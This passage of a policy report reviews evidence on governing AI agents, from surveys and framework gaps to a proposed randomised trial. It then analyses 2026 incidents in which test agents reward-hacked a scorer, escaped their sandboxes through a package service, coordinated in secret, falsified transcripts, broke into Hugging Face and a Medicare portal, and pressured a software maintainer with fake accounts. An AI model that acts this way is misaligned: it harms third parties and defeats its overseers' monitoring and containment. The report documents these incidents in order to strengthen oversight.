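Public evidence is scarcest on the points buyers most need to check. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its agent platform but published neither the method nor the results. Seven agents publish stable details that let a website recognise them, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. The housing office's website would have trouble telling an applicant's personal assistant from a person if the assistant were one of those six.

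The Index measures what companies disclose, and a company may test its agent thoroughly without publishing anything. Only one of the five agents from Chinese companies had a published safety framework, but Staufer and colleagues caution that the companies may comply without documenting it publicly. They conclude that voluntary reporting isn't enough and that governments may need to require reporting. That seems right for buyers, who can't rely on unpublished tests.

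The Index also stopped collecting information on 31 December 2025, three weeks before Singapore launched its framework. It therefore can't show how developers responded to the agent frameworks of 2026, but later researchers can fill in the same 240 fields to see whether disclosure has improved.

### What builders do

Interviews give more direct evidence of what developers do. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers, who each chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce and listed the controls they used. Fifteen had made the agent less adaptable, for instance by giving it a fixed workflow. Fourteen had added checks on its actions, eleven had filtered the data going in or out, and nine had restricted its access. Seven had required users to confirm or revise what it did. Because each developer discussed only one risk, the other 28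 may also have had approval steps elsewhere in their products.

These are mostly the controls the frameworks recommend. But the developers lacked reliable ways to check whether their controls worked, so the chain breaks between the second step and the third. One developer said "the constraints are not really constraints", because the agent could violate them.

The interviews also help explain why teams leave controls out. Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering work, twelve the loss of performance and nine the lack of time. Fifteen saw some risks as another team's responsibility. Eleven gave a risk higher priority because of regulation, with the GDPR and the EU's AI Act as important motives, which is modest evidence that binding rules change what engineers work on. The average company probably does less, because IBM has an AI ethics board and Lee and colleagues recruited only people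 who had already worked on agents' risks.

Some limits on agents were common before any government asked for them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, including 86 who worked on deployed agents, and interviewed 20 teams. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of production agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. The teams limited autonomy because longer runs were unreliable. Researchers would therefore need to know what the same teams did in 2025 before crediting Singapore or the six agencies with short runs and human checks found in 2026.

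Users may also lack the settings they need. In a survey that accompanied their interviews, Salerno and colleagues found that 56.1% of software practitioners wanted finer control over what agents can access, and 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs. Agents often have to rely on the operating system's permissions, which were not designed for agents. An office can therefore adopt a least-privilege policy but be unable to implement it with the product it bought.

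### Surveys of the organisations that use agents

Many surveys of deployers come from companies that would profit from the problems they report. EY (2026), which sells audits and other assurance services, announced in September that companies were deploying autonomous AI faster than they were building controls for it. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars. Of these, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said it could not detect unauthorised agents in its own systems.

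Among companies that were piloting or deploying agents, about half had not updated their governance for them, and 47% had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deadline. With roughly 200 respondents, the 47% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Even at 40%, bypassing governance to meet a deadline would be common. The 98% figure overstates how many companies have taken the first step, because having a general AI policy is not the same as adopting a government's agent framework.

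Neely also reports that 92% of the organisations that used formal assurance reviews found problems, and that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. This result helps EY most, since EY sells such reviews. It is plausible, because careful reviews of new systems usually find problems. But the figure doesn't show how serious the problems were or whether the companies' own staff could have found them for less.

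Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, studied organisations with agents in that system. Only 43% had completed a permission review, according to *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026). An agent there may be able to read whatever its user can, including a folder that a colleague shared too widely years ago, so organisations should review permissions before switching it on.

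Another survey, described in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), found that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while 49% could audit every action. If both figures cover the same organisations, at least 21% let agents act without sign-off and can't audit everything they do (70 + 51 − 100). Singapore's framework accepts agents that act without approval, but it expects the organisation to log and audit them, which these organisations can't fully do.

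*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said their AI could act on its own. Despite the large sample, the 87% figure is little help in identifying which controls are missing, because few managers would claim that their controls need no improvement. The survey is connected with Vanson Bourne, a market research company that often works for technology suppliers.

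The research firm EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). An organisation with poor logs would notice fewer such actions, so the worst-run organisations may be among the 35% that reported none.

### What Singapore's case studies measured

Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework contains 14 case studies from organisations that build, test or use agents, plus one by IMDA on OpenClaw. They give more information than a survey would about how to carry out a control, because each describes a real system.

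GovTech, for example, released coding agents in phases, starting with Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025 and adding Claude Code in April 2026. The first phase led it to change its controls. People were getting too many approval requests, so GovTech let them choose a sandbox in which the agent could run some commands without approval. Developers also found it cumbersome to connect to outside tools, so GovTech replaced complicated local containers with the coding tools' own sandboxes and, where available, a managed gateway.

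Both changes made developers more likely to use the controls instead of working around them. But they also replaced approvals with a sandbox, and the case study gives no count of blocked actions, security incidents or harmful commands before and after, so readers can't tell whether the sandbox protects as well. GovTech started three months before Singapore published its framework, so the framework records what GovTech was already doing and did not cause it.

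According to Tencent's case study, CodeBuddy's default permissions depend on the risk of each action, but users and organisations can change them for each project. Tencent suggests looser settings for an internal documentation site and stricter ones for a project with passwords or live systems. This is sensible if people choose correctly, but the evidence on approval habits gives reason to doubt that they always will. The case study does not report how many projects use loose settings or how often the extra check on suspicious commands stops something harmful, though Tencent could probably count both.

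Where the case studies do contain figures, these mostly concern savings.

| Organisation | Control | Figure reported | Figure that would help judge safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dayos | Agent resolves only low-risk, reversible IT requests alone; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks | $121,000 a year saved on software licences | Share of audited requests the agent got wrong |
| Cyber Sierra | A second model and similarity scores check each answer to a security questionnaire | More than 100 hours of work cut to 15 minutes | Share of wrong answers that passed both checks |
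| GovTech | Release in phases | Dates of the phases | Incidents in each phase |
| Tencent | Approval according to risk | None | Harmful commands approved and stopped |

Some controls were also unfinished. The pharmaceutical company MSD was still building the software to enforce its rules on the most autonomous agents, although it planned to finish it before allowing such agents. The strongest evidence that controls work comes from the two cases with deliberate tests, Google's trial with Singaporean agencies and Knovel's test at the property company CDL. Google's trial is also one of the few cases with a reported agent failure.

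IMDA's cases include few failures because it invites organisations to submit practical examples of responsible deployment, and a company whose agent has deleted a customer's records has little reason to volunteer. Fourteen such examples can show that a control is practical, but not how many organisations use it or whether it prevents more harm than a cheaper one. IMDA could make the next edition more useful by asking each contributor to report one failure, the number of actions its agent took and how many of those people had to reverse.

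### Government trials and audits

Large government trials have often measured convenience. In late 2024, Britain's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts and summarises text. Participants estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial of Copilot and found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. People can misjudge the effect of a tool they use every day, which is a reason to distrust their estimates of its safety too.

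Neither trial tested an agent that could pay money or change a resident's file. A trial of the housing agent would need to count wrong refunds, files opened without a reason and applicants who had to complain before the office corrected an error.

Audit offices can check compliance more rigorously than a survey can, because they can demand documents and compare them with the systems in use. A survey that asks only whether an organisation has a policy would miss failures to follow it. In 2025 Australia's national audit office examined how the country's tax office governed AI and judged the arrangements only partly effective. It found that about three-quarters of the AI models in use had no completed data ethics assessment, though the tax office's own policy called for one.

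Auditors could do the same for agents at little expense. Australia's security manual now recommends a register of AI agents. An auditor could compare an agency's register with the accounts active last month and count the agents missing from the register.

### What the frameworks leave out

Even an organisation that followed a framework perfectly would still be exposed to risks the framework doesn't cover. Several researchers have looked for such gaps by comparing frameworks with lists of agent risks.

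*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The OWASP Agentic Security Initiative, from a non-profit that publishes security guidance, scored highest at 65.3%. The frameworks scored lowest on unpredictable agent behaviour (a mean of 1.231) and data leaks (1.340). Five threats appeared in none of the frameworks.

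OWASP's winning score of 65.3% is probably less impressive than it looks. The paper uses a three-point scale and treats an average of 2 as the minimum to expect, so the scores appear to run from 1 to 3. If 65.3% is the average score divided by three, a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33%. Measured from the bottom of the scale, OWASP's result would be about 48%, which would explain the paper's finding that no framework covers the majority of any category.

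The list of threats also has weaknesses. A generative model proposed about 1,700 candidate threats, and one certified specialist reviewed them in the first round. The paper appeared in March 2026, before the six agencies' guidance, China's Opinions and the October practices, so it does not cover them.

Other assessments also find that older documents fit agents poorly. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for AI audits, found that all the frameworks strongly connected to agent risks were published in 2025 or 2026. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) says that NIST's general AI framework provides a vocabulary for managing risk but no specific instructions for agents.

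Risks from several agents working together remain the most consistent gap in coverage. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a CSET report by researchers at Georgetown University and MIT, used a language model to sort more than 950 governance documents by the risks they cover. Multi-agent risks were among the three least covered, and they remained near the bottom in the version that the MIT AI Risk Repository publishes online. Most of these documents concern AI in general, so the result partly reflects how new agents are.

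A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) maps controls for agents and lists gaps in the mapping, including multi-agent systems, tool supply chains and agents that improve themselves, which change after the organisation has assessed them. The mapping also omits the retirement of agents, as most of the government frameworks do. Its broadest gap is agents that pursue a harmful goal while functioning exactly as built. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out a related limit in Singapore's framework, whose types of risk describe what happens when an agent malfunctions.

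*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses part of this gap with controls for agents that interact across organisations. But it excludes failures in which people don't follow the agreed rules. This is a reasonable way to limit the scope of a technical report, but the surveys suggest that such failures are common.

Coverage scores help find omissions, but a higher score doesn't mean better protection, because a long document can mention a threat without offering a remedy. A single strong control, such as a refund tool that sends money only to the original payer, can block dozens of attacks that its author never listed.

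### How to measure the effect on harm

None of the studies described here compares harm in organisations that follow a framework with harm in similar organisations that don't. A simple comparison would mislead because careful organisations are more likely to adopt a framework and would probably have fewer accidents even without it. British government figures, for example, show 92% fewer insurance claims from organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, a basic security scheme, but some of that difference surely comes from the kind of organisation that signs up. Better logs would distort the comparison in the other direction, because an organisation that starts to monitor its agents will discover errors it used to miss.

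A randomised trial could deal with both problems. Suppose 40 cities buy the same housing agent. All keep the legally required safeguards and install the same logging from the first day. Twenty cities, chosen by lottery, immediately introduce a fuller set of controls, such as tokens for single cases, a narrow refund tool and approval of whole plans. The other 20 follow six months later, so no city goes without these controls for long.

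During those six months, outside reviewers check a random sample of cases from every city without knowing which group the city is in. They count wrong refunds, needless access to files and mistaken decisions. They also count delays for applicants, because a control that stops the agent from working would also stop its errors. Every month, testers try a forbidden action in each city. If the fuller controls made no difference, the test results would show whether cities had failed to install them or had installed controls that didn't help. The supplier has to update the agent in all 40 cities on the same day, because otherwise a new model could explain the result.

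If 2% of cases normally contain a harmful error and the controls halve that rate, the reviewers need about 2,300 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because cases from the same city resemble each other. For the same reason, adding cities would help more than adding cases. Reviewing 10,000 cases at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work, which 40 cities could share.

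A trial of this size is too small to show whether the controls prevent rare disasters. If one case in 10,000 led to a serious breach and the controls halved that rate, each group would need about 470,000 cases to detect the difference. Investigators have to learn what they can about such harm from individual incidents.

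## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI repeatedly got past the limits of their training and test environments. In July, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next three months, the public also learned of an intrusion into an Australian government portal, a British government test in which an agent acted against a real software project, and several smaller cases at OpenAI.

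Unlike the housing agent, these agents worked for organisations that build or test AI. But they encountered many of the controls that the frameworks recommend, and the Hugging Face case is documented well enough to examine those controls one at a time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure the models' full ability. It relied on the test environment to contain the agents. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal package service. The agents were not supposed to communicate with each other.

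Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves. Agents rarely gave up on a task, and many looked for ways to cheat instead. They used the package service to leave each other messages, and they also reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in it.

Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's first public explanation, in July, was that the models were after test solutions (OpenAI, 2026), but the investigators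 found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

From 11 to 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 server instances at Hugging Face, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently related to cybersecurity tests. The agents also used credentials left exposed online to access accounts on four other services.

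Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack and that it had found no tampering with its public models or datasets. On 21 July, ten days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI confirmed that they were its own.

### Five signals before the tests stopped

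OpenAI had evidence of trouble much earlier, as its own timeline shows.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
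| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator access | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials, fixed the known flaws and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the tests that day and found the link to Hugging Face the next |

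The June alert is the most instructive. The monitor worked, and the responders correctly identified the test and the message board behind the activity, but staff then wrongly judged that the test could continue. OpenAI concedes that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. But agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

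Response time also mattered. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 entries in a store of OpenAI's passwords and keys.

OpenAI says that its present monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI was judging its own new system, and it already knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if staff had again let the test run. OpenAI now addresses that weakness more directly by expecting staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The housing office could copy this rule at no cost.

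### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

The known harm from the Medicare hack is small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. However, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

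The delay was more serious. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the access to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to 10 September, 84 days later. The Chinese broadcaster 青州广电 reports in *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) that the notice went to a public mailbox. Albanese told the public about the access on 23 September. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) point to delays within the Australian government as well.

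An agency that kept detailed logs for 60 days would have deleted its records of such a visit before the notice arrived. A housing office can publish a security contact and have someone read the messages every day, though it can't make an AI company report faster.

### The British test

In July, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, says no harm resulted. In its own assessment the same month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

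AISI had chosen to run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so two of the most basic controls were missing. The incident was public by August, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with its interim advice on sandboxes.

AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. That the model attacked even with this information strongly supports putting controls outside the model. The original incident also shows that even specialists can mistakenly leave a test agent connected to the outside world, so a city's supplier could too.

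### The wider set at OpenAI

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's October report *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) summarises six cases disclosed in September, which included models that concealed mistakes, acquired credentials without permission and communicated between environments that should have been isolated. In another case, agents took over a German wiki forum. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) criticises the company for its silence about that case.

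The break-in at Hugging Face remains the most severe case OpenAI has found. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company writes that it first understood the event mainly as a security problem, and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. How an event is classified affects which team responds. A security team looks for the flaw and closes it, as OpenAI's did in early July, whereas a team that studies model behaviour might have asked why so many agents were looking for flaws. OpenAI is now writing a joint procedure for such events, which names the teams that must take part and who may stop an experiment.

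### The incidents against the recommended controls

The table compares the three main cases with controls from the six-agency guidance, Singapore's framework and the US October practices. "Unclear" means the published facts don't support a judgement. The shorter accounts of OpenAI's other cases contain too little detail to grade this way.

| Control | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | British test |
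|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet access | Present, failed | Unclear | Absent |
| Separation between agents | Present, failed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Separate credentials for each agent | Absent; many agents shared one login to the package service | Unclear | Unclear |
| Safeguards against cyber misuse | Switched off for the test | Unclear | Switched off for the test |
| Monitoring | Worked in part; staff underestimated the alerts | Probably failed, given the 84 days | Unclear |
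| Power to stop the agent | Present; unused on 27 June, used on 19 July | Unclear | AISI paused its riskiest tests afterwards |
| Logs | Mostly worked; investigators could reconstruct events | Good enough to find the access later | Good enough to replay the scenario |
| Defences of the affected organisation | Failed at first, then detected and contained the attack | Failed to keep the agent out | Unclear |
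| Notice to the affected organisation | One day after the 19 July alert | 84 days after the access | Unclear |

The agents shared a login, whereas the six agencies recommend a separate identity for every agent. Separate credentials would have made the agents easier to tell apart and cut off, but would not have prevented the break-in by themselves. After OpenAI removed the shared login on 5 and 6 July, the agents got out again within two days through a different flaw.

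OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked at least one agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but the agent then got around them through the package service. Every sandbox needed that service, so a flaw in it weakened the isolation of all of them. When the housing office lists what an agent can reach, it should therefore include shared components, such as the document store or the supplier's update server.

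Logs worked comparatively well, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may concern different records. Either way, the finding supports checking an agent's transcript against records the agent can't edit.

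Only the victim, Hugging Face, detected the main attack while it was happening. It used its own AI to find and analyse the intrusion, which few city offices could do.

### Agents that met other agents

Investigations of a single case can still contain useful numbers. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, and the 1,200 that used the message board were at most about 6% of them. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% quickly joined. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

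A tester who ran each agent alone would have seen neither the board nor its effect. Vaid's experiments on cheating in teams suggested the same thing, although Vaid designed them to produce the effect, which arose here without anyone planning it.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness it uses in its coding product could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of the earlier level. This large improvement supports the view that a harness matters. But if it had reduced the 1,200 agents to 12, those 12 could still have begun the same process, though more slowly, because a single agent started the message board.

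### How far the evidence reaches

An incident can prove that a control can fail, but not how often it fails. Calculating the failure rate would also require a count of the runs in which nothing happened, and no such count exists. If OpenAI's 19 cases came from 100,000 comparable runs, the rate would be about one in 5,000. If they came from ten million, it would be about one in 500,000. The number of failures is also uncertain, because one "case" may involve a single agent or 700.

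The sample also depends on how much each developer searched. OpenAI found many of the behaviours by reviewing millions of past runs with better detection methods, under intense public scrutiny. A developer that searched less would have fewer incidents to publish. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* mentions disclosures by two other laboratories after the Hugging Face case. These suggest that the problem is not confined to one company, but they don't show which company's agents are safest.

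This record includes almost no cases in which a control worked. If a narrow refund tool blocks a bad payment, nobody writes a technical report about it. Counting only failures would make every control look worse than it is, and the most widely used controls would look worst.

Most frameworks address deployers, but the best-documented failures happened during training and testing at developers and a government institute. Several conditions there were unusual. The testers had switched off safeguards, the tasks called for hacking, and OpenAI let some agents work far longer than its products allow. A housing agent with four tools and a fixed procedure has much less opportunity to do harm. The July attack is therefore a poor guide to how ordinary office software will behave.

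Some findings should still carry over. Impossible tasks are common in offices. For example, an applicant may be unable to supply a payslip because the employer has closed, and an agent told to complete every file then has a reason to invent a way around the requirement. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to turn to the message board when their tasks were harder and they had worked on them for longer. Deployers can give the agent an accepted way to report that a task can't be done, count such reports as proper results, and limit how long the agent may keep trying.

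Better investigations would narrow the uncertainty. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was unpaid and unusually open, with access to more than a thousand transcripts, but it did not cover the earlier warnings, how OpenAI handled them or the fixes it plans. On those points, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account. METR wants independent researchers to be able to rerun the models involved, interview staff, see complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

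### The UN panel and its critics

On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, devoted its first thematic brief to the Hugging Face case. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is that cybersecurity basics were neglected, but the panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

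The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it cautions that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. The panel's summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, also notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as shared incident reporting, without recommending any of them.

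Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the UN's AI panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects established liability rules. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour could end up building the company's defence.

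OpenAI's own report contains evidence for both the critics and the panel. People at the company chose the shared login, left impossible tasks in the test, let the test continue after the June alert and restarted it a day after the July repair, all of which supports the critics. The panel's view is supported by one of the training runs behind the main model. The model probed infrastructure beyond its task more often as the run went on, partly because successful probing earned it a reward. That finding does not excuse OpenAI, which trained the model, but it does mean that a better sandbox would not have removed the tendency.

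Researchers disagree about how many such incidents better containment could prevent. Those cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi, interviewed by 青州广电, believes that adequate guardrails and outside supervision would prevent the great majority. The agents' return two days after the July repair is only weak evidence for the first view, because one flawed service let them bypass most of the other limits, and nobody has yet seen how such agents perform against several independent limits.

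### What governments changed

Britain was the fastest to issue practical advice. In August, the NCSC warned about exposed credentials and sandbox escapes, the two areas where OpenAI's environment had been weakest.

China's standards committee released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, with a section on AI that carries out cyberattacks by itself. 青州广电 reports that the framework calls for compulsory human approval of key decisions and a unique identity for each agent. The committee has published a new version every year since 2024, so a revision was due anyway. In the United States, the most direct change in guidance was the October practices for control incidents, which apply to the testing stage, where most of these failures occurred.

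The six cybersecurity agencies changed less. They kept their restriction to low-risk tasks, and the incidents give them no reason to relax it.

Investigators may eventually add more than the new guidance does. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues list inquiries into the Hugging Face case by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a group of state attorneys general. The attorneys general of Alabama, California, Florida and Montana are making separate inquiries. These investigators can often demand internal documents, which could show why staff let the test continue in June.

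In India, the incidents revived an argument over binding rules. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured told Business Standard that the country needs a regulator that can investigate incidents and delay a release. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, would keep rules for models voluntary for now but set binding rules for uses such as hiring, credit and public services, because India mostly deploys models that others have built. His approach would suit the housing agent, but it would not have helped the Indian organisations in CERT-In's October alert, because the agents that entered their systems were ones they had never deployed.
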